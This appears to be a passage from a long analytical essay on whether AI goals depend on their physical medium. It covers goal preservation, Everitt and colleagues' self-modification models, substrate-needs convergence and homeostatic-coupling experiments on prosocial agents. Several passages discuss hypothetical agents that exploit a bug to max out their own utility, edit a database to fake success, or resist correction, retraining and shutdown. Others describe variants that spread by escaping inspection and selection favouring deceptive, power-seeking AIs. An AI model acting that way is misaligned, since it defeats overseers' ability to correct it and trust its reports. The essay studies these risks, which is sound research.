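Some of an agent's reasons to change its goals depend on its medium. A person can't easily prove to a stranger what she values, but software that others can inspect and edit might do so routinely. Bostrom suggests that such agents could enforce deals by transparently changing their own goals. An agent might also change its goals to save memory. If a controller hasn't found anyone asleep in the channel for forty years, and storing its concern for such people takes a lot of memory, it may reasonably delete that concern. Omohundro thinks an agent would rarely need to save memory this way. Still, the theory of goal preservation itself predicts that agents that are easy to read and edit will have reasons to change their values that humans mostly lack.

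Bostrom argues that if software agents can swap bodies and memories or duplicate themselves, it might make more sense to identify an agent by its final values than by its body or its past. Keeping the same goals would then be a large part of what survival means. On this view, an agent's goals become more important to it when it no longer has a single, irreplaceable life.

### What an agent needs in order to keep its goals

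Omohundro's argument is informal, and it assumes an agent that scores its options in a particular way. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) formally proved that an agent that rewrites itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when the argument fails.

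In the model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the utility function (or the policy, the rule for choosing actions) that the agent will use at the next step. The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The maximum total is therefore 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

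One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug. Typing a certain command instead of a move will make its utility function return 1 whatever happens on the board. Suppose the agent expects a total utility of 6 if it goes on playing properly. If it uses the bug, the altered agent will have no reason to play well and will earn only 1 by the original utility function. Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how its designers told it to add up future utility.

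| How the agent scores the future | Use the bug | Play on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: by whatever goal it will have by then | 10 | 6 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant: by its present goal, assuming it will keep playing as it does now | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic: by its present goal, allowing for how its altered self would play | 1 | 6 | Plays on |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. An optimal choice for the hedonistic agent is to change its utility function so that everything gets the highest score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it changes itself, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent is safe, because all its optimal policies, however they break ties, make only changes that are harmless by its original utility function.

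In the worst case of the hedonistic failure, the altered chess player wants only to stay switched on and keep anyone from restoring its old goal. An agent that began with a human purpose would end up caring only about survival, much as the strong claim predicts, but the cause would be a mistake in how someone defined its value function rather than the agent's medium. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built around reinforcement learning may be prone to this mistake, so the designed learner is at some risk.

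To preserve its goal, an agent therefore has to predict how a change would affect its later behaviour and judge that behaviour by its present goal. In the model, the agent is assumed to know which of its actions will modify it and how. A real agent might change its goal by accident, thinking it was only installing a faster planner.

The agent also needs a goal definite enough to protect. Omohundro expects advanced systems to develop one, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles. He thinks a system able to examine itself would remove such flaws and end up with an explicit utility function, even if its builders had left its goals implicit in complicated code. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may lose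 little by keeping them. He adds that humans often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what their values are. The warden's upload would presumably inherit that vagueness, if copying her brain's functional organisation preserved her mind.

The remaining condition is that the agent controls the changes. The proof by Everitt and colleagues is narrower than people sometimes assume, because it covers only an agent that changes itself, not one that somebody or something else changes. When a water authority retrains its language model every spring, the model doesn't compare expected utilities to decide whether to be retrained. Nor does an agent choose when its memory is damaged, or when an employer keeps some copies and deletes others. A realistic agent has a reason to resist all of these changes, but may not be able to.

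If the designers specified the first utility function badly, a realistic agent that can resist correction will do so. The same problem can affect an agent that learns human values as it goes, like the one Sarma and Hay propose. Everitt and colleagues point out that if learning works by replacing the utility function, the agent will want to stop learning and keep its early errors, because it would judge every later function by its first one and find it worse.

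An agent can also keep a goal without keeping what people meant by it. Omohundro describes a chess robot whose goal refers to an internal register that counts its wins, so the robot can meet the goal by raising the count. Similarly, a controller whose goal is for the authority's database to show no drownings could keep that goal for a century and meet it by editing the database.

### Indifference without a missing body

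People who think that goals do not depend on the medium are often at least as worried about human survival as those who think that machines need bodies. They expect an artificial agent to treat people as ordinary objects if nobody manages to give it the goal of caring about them.

The best-known statement of this fear is in Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that having no particular reason to hurt people would not lead such an agent to leave them alone, because living things contain a great deal of usable energy and an agent that assigns no value to people has no reason to leave that energy where it is. In his exchange with Caplan, Yudkowsky made the same point in economic terms, describing a living human as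 an opportunity cost to a machine that wants paperclips.

This account doesn't require the machine to have needs. Omohundro argues that a powerful chess robot would resist being unplugged, much as Russell argues about a machine fetching coffee. It would also try to acquire more computers and energy, with no prior concern about whom it hurt. He compares it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. The robot's motive for self-defence comes from its goal of playing chess, whereas Heylighen and Bruiger expect a system with no stakes of its own to have no such motive.

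Giving an agent a modest goal may not do much to limit the resources it uses. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count, and then to verify that check. Each test would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would continue if the resources were free and it had nothing better to do. It would stop sooner if it had to pay for electricity or also wanted to avoid disturbing its neighbours.

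The two sides therefore recommend different remedies for the same behaviour. Man and Damasio would give the controller a vulnerable body along with empathy. Someone persuaded by Omohundro would reply that a vulnerable body gives a paperclip maximiser one more thing to protect, and that the controller lacks a final value concerning people. With that value, it would pass the replacement test without ever having been cold or hungry. The difficulty would be giving the controller that value, which the orthogonality thesis does not make easy.

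This argument does not depend on a prejudice in favour of biological life. A person can hope for a future full of artificial minds that enjoy themselves in ways no human would understand, and still expect most possible AIs not to create such a future. Wanting strangers to flourish on their own terms is itself a value. Humans who hold it tend to assume that any thinking being would come to share it, but an agent could understand it perfectly without sharing it. Giving the agent more complicated goals wouldn't necessarily help, since those goals could also give no weight to people.

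This side also doesn't have to assume that machines are cold. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that assumption in *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies their 2025 book. They argue that a mind running on a computer need not think like a computer, just as human thought need not resemble the chemistry of neurotransmitters. Aeroplanes, for example, fly without flapping their wings. The argument works equally well against people who expect silicon to make a mind harmless. But its examples are about abilities such as flying, drawing and playing chess, so it shows that a machine can do what a brain does by other means, and leaves open whether any particular machine will want what a person wants. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the differences between machines and people to have strange results.

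### Can an agent without human values tell what is relevant?

Heylighen thinks Bostrom misunderstands intelligence by putting an agent's knowledge and its values on separate axes. Heylighen argues that no agent could act intelligently in the real world if the two were really separate, because values let an agent ignore almost everything.

AI researchers call this difficulty the *frame problem*. An agent can't examine every sequence of events that might bear on its goal, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. In Heylighen's chess example, about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns give 30⁶⁰ sequences, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Outside games and texts, there is no fixed list of moves to search through.

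Animals manage because their senses and feelings have already picked out what is worth attention. According to Heylighen, language models manage because they have learned from human writing which continuations are plausible, and this plausibility depends on human values as well as facts. If someone asks a model to maximise paperclip production, its answer will be about wire and machinery. Heylighen puts the probability that it will propose using human flesh at zero, except perhaps if the model has read commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment.

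Heylighen also argues that an agent that followed a single utility function and ignored everything else would bring back the frame problem. To remove all obstacles to making paperclips, it would have to plan for rust, termites, lightning and burrowing rodents, and then for the ways its precautions interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal because of the termites would lead to more rust. He grants that forcing a system to maximise one measure would invite harmful shortcuts, but he thinks it astronomically unlikely that such an agent could do everything needed to exterminate humanity.

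No physical agent can calculate every consequence of every action, but Bostrom's thesis doesn't require that. An agent with a strange goal can use rules of thumb, as other agents do. Deep Blue couldn't calculate every possible continuation of a chess game when it beat Garry Kasparov, and, as *If Anyone Builds It* points out, it played without the kind of thoughts that Kasparov had. A chess program needs some way to tell promising positions from hopeless ones, but it can do this without caring about its opponent.

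Heylighen can answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, and he accepts that more computing power helps a great deal in such worlds. A better reply to him draws on his own account of animals. A bat's echolocation distinguishes insects from obstacles and empty space in the dark, in a world as open as ours. Because the bat values food, a moth is extremely relevant to it. A burglar quickly notices which houses have dogs. Filters for relevance have to suit the agent's goals, and an agent that wanted only decimals of pi would need filters that drew its attention to faster chips, cheap electricity and the people who might cut off the supply, because those people would be obstacles to its goal.

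The frame problem shows that an intelligent agent needs values of some kind, which Bostrom never denied, but not that those values must be human or kind. Heylighen's argument is stronger as a claim about likelihood, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't address. If the only practical way to learn what matters in an open world is to read what humans have written, agents built that way will probably pick up some human concern along with the competence. It is harder to say how much. Heylighen thinks public texts are very unlikely to contain plans for murder or embezzlement, but crime novels, court reports and histories are full of them. His other example is a model that completes "Killing innocent people is" with words of condemnation. This shows what the model would write about killing, but not whether the same condemnation would guide it through a long task after further training that rewarded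 it for finishing.

Heylighen's account weakens the case for goal preservation more than the case for orthogonality. The inequality requires the same U on both sides, but Heylighen denies that evolved agents have a single utility function, and says the same of language models. They have many partly inconsistent values, and circumstances determine which one prevails. He regards this as an advantage, since each value restrains the excesses of the others, but it isn't clear which value the agent would use to judge a proposed change. In a dry year, a controller that cares about both people and turbines might accept a patch that makes it slower to respond to minor flood warnings, because it is then more concerned about the turbines. The next year it might accept another. Each patch would satisfy whichever concern was strongest at the time, and after twenty of them the controller might have values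 that it would have rejected outright at the beginning.

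## The argument that machines' physical needs win out in the long run

A machine that builds and repairs itself would change in ways it never considered, as well as in ways it chose. Some of the unconsidered changes would spread only because they helped the changed parts last longer or multiply. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, argues that such changes would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for living things, whatever the first machines valued. Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from Landry, explained it to AI researchers in *The Control Problem* (2023) under the name *substrate-needs convergence*. A later series of posts, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, introduces it to readers who think of AI safety mainly as giving a machine the right goals.

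Landry and Ellen support the strong claim in an unusual way. Jonas and Heylighen think machines lack needs of their own, but Landry and Ellen think a machine able to maintain itself would have needs that conflict with ours. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the machine feels anything, or on any single agent changing its mind.

### A machine as a population of parts

The argument covers only what Ellen calls self-sufficient learning machinery. Such machinery keeps learning, is made of hard, standardised parts, and can run, repair and replace those parts without help from people or any other living thing. Today's language models do not meet this definition, because people still run the mines, chip plants and power stations they depend on. A company or an economy that had automated all of these would meet it, even if nobody had set out to build a single intelligent agent.

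Suppose the valley's water authority has become a system of this kind. It digs its own ore, makes its own chips and builds its own pumps. It must keep replacing worn parts, and the replacements are never quite the same as the originals. Its software learns from new inputs, assembly varies slightly, and old parts get new connections. Most of these differences do nothing or cause faults. But suppose one pump design happens to shake silt loose, the silt settles downstream, and clearing it takes more pumps. The factory builds more of the same design to meet the demand. The design spreads because of a side effect that nobody was monitoring, even though the authority never chose to have more silt and the pumps have no goals.

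Ellen contrasts this with the kind of danger Omohundro's chess robot poses, where the machine's own planning produces the harmful behaviour. In Ellen's case, the planning could be harmless, while the surroundings determine which parts become more numerous by next year.

The same process could act on goals. According to *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), the summary that opens the later series, goals that favour growth might at first be added to the original human-friendly ones and later replace them, because a part wholly devoted to growth would spread faster than one only partly devoted to it. An agent's reasons for protecting its present goals would do little to prevent this, since they apply only to changes it can recognise and refuse.

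### How fast a small advantage spreads

Natural selection needs three conditions, none of which requires genes: the members of a population must differ, later members must inherit the differences, and some of the differences must affect how well members last or spread.

Let *p* be the share of pumps that have the silt-loosening design, and suppose the design spreads 1 per cent faster per generation than its rivals. Its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), then grow by a factor of 1.01 each generation. If it starts as 0.1 per cent of all pumps, its odds are 1 to 999, and it reaches half the population when the odds are even. The number of generations is

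n = ln 999 / ln 1.01 ≈ 694

| Advantage per generation | Generations from 0.1% to half | Time, at one generation a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 6,910 | about 576 years |
| 1% | about 694 | about 58 years |
| 10% | about 72 | about 6 years |

Ellen expects machines to reproduce their hardware in days to months, so the monthly figures are at the slow end of that range. The calculation also assumes that the advantage stays constant and that nobody interferes.

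Interference could work even if it missed most of the silt-loosening pumps. If inspectors find and scrap a fraction *c* of them in each generation, the odds are multiplied by 1.01 × (1 − *c*), which is less than one whenever *c* is above about 0.99 per cent. Inspectors who missed 98 of every 100 would still gradually drive the design out. Ellen replies that inspection removes only the variants it can detect, so the undetectable ones, for which *c* is zero, keep spreading. The checks therefore favour whatever escapes them, which supports the argument better than any general remark about the power of evolution.

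The first condition can also be challenged, because machines can copy far more accurately than animals can. A critic replying to Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* (2023) suggests a large population of identical systems that repeatedly check one another's entire software and switch off any corrupted copy. The critic thinks this could keep lasting corruption close to zero until the end of the universe. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025), the researcher Anders Sandberg discusses how hard it is to design reliable AI. He says that once error-prone processes are below a certain error threshold, people can combine them into a process that fails far less often. With majority voting, for example, if each of three units fails independently 1 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. With five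 units, it is wrong about once in 100,000 decisions.

That calculation assumes that errors occur independently. If five identical controllers all ignore silt, a vote among them won't catch the error. Ellen accepts that error correction works for flipped bits, but denies that its success carries over to viruses that run on the software, to a neural network's mistakes, or to interactions across automated factories. A check that rejected every change would also stop a system from learning. A designer might freeze the few parts that hold the machine's goals and let the rest adapt. *Designing for perpetual control*, a later statement of the argument, includes a footnote on whether stability in those parts would be enough if dangerous changes could build up elsewhere. Neither the critics nor anyone else has settled that question.

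### Whether control can keep up

Suppose the first water authority sincerely wants nobody to drown. To act on that wish, it has to go through a loop that Ellen describes: detect what is happening, model it, simulate what comes next, compare the result with its values, and correct course. Some information is lost at every step. The authority may have no gauge in the bend where the silt settles, its model may treat the riverbed as fixed, and its pumps may be unable to undo the damage even after it notices. Selection doesn't have to detect or model anything. It favours any effect that leads to more copies of a part, whether or not the authority ever measured that effect.

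Ellen and several readers agree that the argument depends on the premise that preserving a machine's original values always takes more control than any system could have. *The Control Problem* leaves out the formal reasoning to stay short. The later summary aims only to make the argument plausible, and offers an intuition instead. A gas in a box is easy to predict because the movements of its molecules average out, while three bodies orbiting one another are hard to predict because any error in measuring them grows exponentially. If a world full of machines is more like the three bodies, no model of it will stay accurate for long.

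But a controller can often hold a system steady without predicting it far ahead. If an error doubles every day, it grows about a billionfold in 30 days. If the controller measures the error each morning and brings it back to its starting size, it never grows beyond double. A helmsman keeps a ship on course this way without forecasting the waves. So the unpredictability of the three bodies isn't enough to establish the premise. Landry and Ellen's argument also requires harmful errors that the controller can't see or can't correct in time.

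In the LessWrong discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a critic points out that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, using backups that cancel small errors before they add up. A defender of the argument replies with a case where errors did add up. A Boeing aircraft lost a door in flight, even though the company and its regulator had procedures to prevent such failures and two sister aircraft had already crashed. Somebody was perhaps distracted, somebody else skipped an inspection, and the lapses combined at a level no one was monitoring.

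The example shows that control can fail after an organisation has tried hard to improve it. It is weaker evidence that failures accumulate until a whole system is lost, since airlines went on flying and investigators could look for the missing bolts. The defender expects AI to be different because the machine keeps learning, so the number of unknown factors never falls. Ellen adds that safeguards for people would slow the machines' spread, and writes that the humans would be the parasites in evolutionary terms. Natural selection preserves an animal's immune system because it helps the animal, whereas a safeguard that stops machines from using a valley because people live there helps the people and hinders the machines.

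However, a safeguard won't necessarily disappear just because it puts machines at a disadvantage. If the machines that have it also control the factories, they can refuse to build machines without it. Leaving out the safeguard then makes a machine less likely to spread.

### One machine or many competitors

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues that a single system controlling the Earth would still be subject to selection, even without rivals, because selection could happen among its parts. In a human body, for example, a cell can turn cancerous and multiply at the body's expense. The immune system suppresses most such cells but misses some. A tumour normally dies with its host, so it doesn't spread to other people. If a single worldwide system failed in this way, no other system would be left to carry on, so its defences would have to be better than a body's.

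But a pump, unlike a cancer cell, doesn't copy itself. If the water authority builds every pump from a protected drawing, differences between individual pumps aren't inherited, so a pump that happens to loosen silt leaves no descendants with the same flaw. The silt example differs only because the design causes the flaw, so each new order repeats it. A single owner could therefore stop a lot of selection by controlling what gets copied, and no rival would be ready to benefit while it spent resources on that control. How much selection would remain depends on how freely its parts can change their own instructions and order their own replacements.

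Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a related argument that depends much more on rivalry. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he expects companies and armed forces to compete by handing work to AI agents. This competition would favour agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. He also argues that species that look after themselves usually have an advantage over those that are altruistic towards other species, and that the same could be true of machines.

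The selection Hendrycks describes could begin while people still own every machine and choose which ones to copy, as when an employer copies only the wardens who never ask for Sunday off. It doesn't require automated mines or any conflict between the physical needs of machines and people. But the people selecting can also change what they select for, so Hendrycks proposes designing agents' motivations carefully, constraining what they may do, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation. Landry and Ellen see no such remedy once machinery is self-sufficient, and conclude that people should not build it.

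### When needs conflict

Even if selection did favour whatever machines need, people would be in danger only if meeting those needs harmed them. Ellen's main example is temperature. Making silicon chips takes heat above 1,400 °C, while computers run best when they are very cold. People would burn at the first temperature and freeze at the second. More generally, hardware is useful because it stays chemically inert, whereas a living body depends on constant chemical reactions within a narrow range of conditions.

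A chip plant keeps its furnace heat inside the furnace, however, and people work a few metres away. Ellen concedes that machines can measure and control temperature, but says the real trouble would come from innumerable subtler conditions, which he doesn't list. A conflict over scale is easier to see. People can live beside a few data centres, but an expanding machine economy would need ever more land, electricity and cooling water. Like the uploads Hanson describes, it could also damage nature without threatening its own survival, so according to *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* it would lack the built-in reason to stop that people have.

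A conflict of needs could also arise without any selection. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Shylock Syndrome* (2016), David Lawrence, César Palacios-González and John Harris doubt that it is safe to assume, as people tend to, that the reasons humans have for respecting one another would also hold between humans and artificial persons. Their reason is that an artificial person might be so different in nature that the two could not live peacefully in the same place. In *The Merchant of Venice*, Shylock claims fellowship with Christians by pointing out that they eat the same food and are "warmed and cooled by the same winter and summer", but an artificial person might have neither in common with humans.

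The philosophers' worry applies even to machines that recognise people as morally important. Two parties can respect each other and still need the same river for incompatible purposes. Neither would see the other as an ordinary object, since each would regret what it did to the other. The worry doesn't imply that machines would lose that respect, so it is weaker support than Landry's argument for the claim that the medium determines final values.

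Keeping machines and living things apart might solve the problem. One critic of *The Control Problem* points out that machines have the rest of the solar system to work with, and that symbiosis between machines and living things might also be possible. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* argues in response that any barrier between the two would have to hold perfectly forever, since a single gap could let through machines that copied themselves until they had consumed the living world. The paper adds that people would need something of economic value to offer the machines in return for maintaining the barrier.

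A single gap would be fatal only if whatever came through it outgrew every response. The pump calculation suggests that this depends on how fast the invader spreads and whether it is detected. People, or machines still on their side, could drive back a visible invader that spread 1 per cent faster per month, but perhaps not one that doubled every day.

### Five hundred years, or never

Landry estimates that selection among the parts of self-sufficient machinery would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in under 500 years. Ellen argues that this process would be much faster than the evolution of life because machine parts could reuse functions that people have already designed, copies of software spread quickly, and hardware takes far less time to reproduce than a human being. The Earth also suits machines less well than it suits living things, so Ellen expects machines to change it more.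 These reasons support a fast process, but *The Control Problem* doesn't show how Landry arrived at 500 years.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion suspects that any proof relies on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. The summary's author denies this, but *Designing for perpetual control* compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. It suggests that if only a tiny fraction of the ways a machine could change are safe, the machine will end up on an unsafe path given enough time.

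Endless time makes failure certain only if the danger doesn't shrink fast enough. If the chance of an irreversible failure is 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for 500 years is about 0.7 per cent. If the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade, the chance of avoiding failure forever is about 82 per cent. Engineers normally learn from accidents, so the defender's claim that the unknowns will never decrease matters a great deal. A growing machine would have more parts that could interact badly, but it might also get better at monitoring them, and nobody knows which would happen faster.

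Some human values have lasted despite an economic reason to drop them. India's Hindu majority has long refused to treat cows simply as meat, although eating them would provide food. A machine civilisation might likewise keep a taboo against taking over places where people live. The comparison is imperfect, because the taboo on eating cows may have some economic benefit. A family with too little land to feed a cow can still keep one for milk if it is allowed to graze elsewhere. Cows also thrive in roughly the same conditions as people, so people give up less to protect them than a machine might have to give up to protect people.

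Defenders of Landry's argument can add that Hinduism is only about four thousand years old, which is brief by the standards of biological evolution. That is still eight times Landry's limit for machines, but generations are probably a better measure than years. Over the roughly 160 human generations in that time, an advantage of 1 per cent per generation would multiply a rival custom's odds only about fivefold. The cows therefore show that a value can persist for a long time under modest pressure, but they are weak evidence about a machine that goes through 160 generations in a few months.

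A commenter on *Designing for perpetual control* asks why the same reasoning wouldn't also imply doom for humanity, which keeps learning and changing without anyone in charge. Ellen's side can answer that people need the living world and machines would not. That explains why human mistakes might be less likely to destroy all life, but anyone who gives this answer also concedes that a population with strong enough reasons to correct its mistakes can keep changing for a long time without completely losing control of itself.

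If people can work out that a kind machine would eventually become dangerous, the machine could work this out too and shut itself down or stop expanding. A defender of the argument replies that if a machine concluded that it couldn't stay aligned with people, it might abandon that goal for another it already had. This could happen if concern for people were one of the machine's many goals. The reply is less convincing for a machine that cared about people above everything else, because learning that it would one day hurt them would give it an excellent reason to stop while it still cared.

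### Whether competition could make machines trustworthy

Competition can reward cooperation as well as selfishness. Human loyalty, fairness and concern for reputation presumably developed partly because people who could trust one another did better than people who couldn't. Machines that deal with each other repeatedly might develop similar habits for similar reasons, even without hunger or a human brain.

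Suppose two machine-run water authorities exchange river data. Each gets 3 from an honest exchange. An authority that cheats an honest partner gets 5, but the partner never trusts it again, and from then on each gets 1 per round. If *w* is the chance that there will be another round, honesty is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total and cheating is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Honesty is worth at least as much as cheating whenever *w* is at least one half. Selection could then favour honest machines, including ones that keep promises out of habit without doing the calculation each time.

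Now suppose one authority is still run by people, and its data are so poor that an honest exchange is worth only 1 to the machine, the same as no cooperation. Cheating once would still gain it 5. The machine then does better by cheating the people, however likely another round is. Machines could trust one another and still exclude people. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, but few people care about a company for its own sake, and a world of only companies would contain little of what people hope to preserve. So even if machines developed familiar values, they might still regard people as ordinary objects.

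The habit might extend beyond the partners that machines benefited from trusting, as human affection has extended to pets. Machines could also form it early, while they still depended on people, and keep it after the dependence ended. How long it lasted would depend partly on how much it disadvantaged the machines that had it. If machines that ignored people began as 0.1 per cent of the population and spread only 0.1 per cent faster per monthly generation, they would need nearly six centuries to become half of it, which would give the other machines time to notice them.

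## Whether concern for others needs a vulnerable body

Selection can preserve a habit of caring about people only if some machine already has that habit. Man and Damasio think a machine would need both a vulnerable body and empathy to develop it. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by giving simulated agents a form of hunger and seeing whether they help one another. Others have studied people who have never felt pain, or who have lost feeling in much of their bodies, to see whether they respond less to other people's suffering.

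### Hungry agents with food to share

Kingson Man took part in the most direct of these tests. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained simulated agents by homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns reward by moving closer to the internal state it needs. A quantity called the drive, D, measures how far away from that state it is. The reward for a step is

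r = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

where D_t is the drive before the step, D_{t+1} is the drive after it, and β is a positive constant. Eating when hungry lowers the drive and earns a reward, while getting hungrier brings a penalty.

The task is based on experiments with capuchin monkeys, which shared food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it. In the simulation, one agent, the possessor, has the food. At each step it either eats or passes the food to its partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 0.1 chance of dropping at each step unless the agent eats, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

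Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor. One knew and cared about only its own energy. Another could also see its partner's energy, but its reward still depended only on its own. A third could not see the partner's energy, but had affective coupling, so that its drive included the partner's:

D = D_possessor + w × D_partner

with the weight *w* set at 0.5. The fourth could see the partner's energy and had the coupling too.

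Neither of the uncoupled possessors learned to share, and their runs stayed short. Both coupled possessors kept themselves and their partners going for much longer. The one that couldn't see its partner's energy passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it. The one that could see it learned to pass food mainly when the partner's energy was low.

### How much coupling it takes

Yoshida and Man show that a possessor concerned only with its own energy always does best by eating. They don't calculate how much coupling would be needed to change this, but the answer for a single step follows from their numbers.

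They define an agent's drive as −ln P\*, where P\* measures how desirable its current state is. P\* is 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low, which gives drives of about 0.05 and 3.00. Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. If the possessor eats the food, its own energy certainly stays high and the partner's stays low. If it passes the food, the partner recovers, but the possessor has a 0.1 chance of dropping to low energy, which adds about 0.29 to its expected drive.

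| Coupling weight *w* | Expected drive after eating | Expected drive after passing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | Eat |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Either |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.37 | Pass |

Sharing is worthwhile for the possessor once *w* is above 0.1. The possessor multiplies the partner's gain by *w* and its own possible loss by 0.1, the chance of losing energy. The gain and the loss are the same size, so the threshold for *w* equals that chance.

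At a weight of 0.5, the possessor still puts itself first when both agents are hungry, and only a weight above 1 would change that. The same arithmetic helps explain why the possessor that couldn't see its partner passed food so often. When its own energy is high, passing food is worthwhile if the chance that the partner's energy is already low exceeds about 11 per cent.

The equation is also a problem for the view that caring requires having something to lose. If we delete D_possessor, so that the possessor has no needs, sharing is the better choice at any weight above zero, because the possessor's own hunger is its only reason not to share in this game. Someone who thinks that caring requires stakes can object that an agent without needs would merely be following a designer's goal. But the same objection applies to the agent with needs, because a designer also chose its weight of 0.5.

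### Reading a partner's hunger

In another task, the partner sits at one end of a row of five squares and the food is at the other, so the possessor has to fetch the food and carry it across. Energy now varies continuously, falling by 0.003 per step and rising by 0.1 with a meal. The drive is the square of the energy's distance from a set point of zero, so a meal lowers it more when the agent is hungrier. Going from −0.6 to −0.5 lowers the drive by 0.11, but going from −0.1 to 0 lowers it by only 0.01. A slightly hungry possessor therefore gains more from feeding a starving partner than from eating, even if the partner's drive counts only half as much as its own.

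Yoshida and Man also made a version in which the possessor had to work out how hungry its partner was. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers computed from its energy by a fixed network that was the same in both agents. The possessor could watch its own expression change with its hunger, train a decoder to estimate energy from expression, and then apply the decoder to its partner. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived over 20 trials, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

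| Decoder | Observes only | Coupled only | Observes and coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 356 ± 29 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,625 ± 499 |
| Untrained | 368 ± 31 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,125 ± 802 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the possessors that only observed their partners probably let them starve. Coupling made the pair last about six times as long. Adding observation to coupling may have helped further, but the two intervals overlap too much to be sure.

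A possessor with an untrained, random decoder can't tell how hungry its partner is, yet many of these pairs lived much longer than uncoupled pairs. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this. They suggest that continuous energy may explain it, since they saw nothing like it in the simpler food-sharing game. Perhaps a random decoder's output still changes as the partner gets hungrier, and in some trials feeding the partner happens to push the output in the direction the possessor favors. That would fit the very wide intervals, and it would mean that some of these agents helped by luck, without correctly representing their partners' needs.

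### What the simulations leave open

Sanyal (2026), an independent engineer, repeated the comparison in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* with a controller small enough to inspect completely. The controller was written by hand and plans ahead but doesn't learn. In a one-step food-sharing task, it switched from eating to sharing at a coupling strength of about 0.91. Sharing left it with 0.54 units of energy instead of 0.79, while its partner ended with 0.44 instead of 0.19. In a longer task, a strength of 0.25 was enough when energy use was low, but when energy use was higher, the controller did not rescue its partner at any strength up to 1. The figure of 0.1 therefore applies only to one game. The coupled controller also stopped helping when Sanyal gave it an incorrect reading of its partner's energy.

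Sanyal points out that without the coupling, a partner's energy couldn't affect how the controller scored its options, so the controller couldn't have helped however much it knew. Nearly the same is true of Yoshida and Man's food-sharing game, where an uncoupled agent holding food always did best to eat it. The reward therefore determined, before any training began, that observing a partner would not be enough to make an agent help. Training did show that coupled agents could learn how to help, including the whole sequence of fetching, carrying and passing food.

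So giving an agent needs of its own didn't make it help others, and the experimenters built in the part that did. In an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man also concluded that helping seems to require some motive beyond an agent's own homeostasis.

This conflicts with the stronger claim in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that agents that share a vulnerable, mortal condition can come to care by depending on one another over a long time. That paper treats Yoshida and Man's result as support, and the result does support the part of the argument about coupling. But the experiments are a poor test of whether care could develop without coupling, because in the food-sharing and corridor tasks the partner depends on the possessor for food but can never help the possessor in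 return.

A third task comes closer. Two agents move around a field, and either can feed the other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until its companion brings it food, and at each step each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that puts it in this state. Each agent may need the other one day, but the uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help. However, they discounted the future by 1 per cent per step, so a benefit 500 steps away counted for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one, and an agent waits about 2,000 steps on average for its own accident. An agent that discounted the future less might find it worthwhile to keep its potential rescuer alive.

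Death also reduces these agents' reward surprisingly little. If we ignore the discount, the total reward over a run is β times the difference between the first drive and the last, because the intermediate drives cancel. A possessor that is well fed when its partner starves loses no reward, even though the starvation ends the run for both. Such an agent has needs but hardly any reason to avoid death. It is not mortal in the sense that matters in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment*, where no reset follows death.

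*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment* also describes a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet could move around more. The agent was trying to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible, with the pet's states counted among them, and had not been given a goal of helping. This suggests that an agent that counts another's states as part of its own future could help without any link to the other's distress. But the experimenters had again chosen to include the other creature, and they did not show that an agent would do so on its own.

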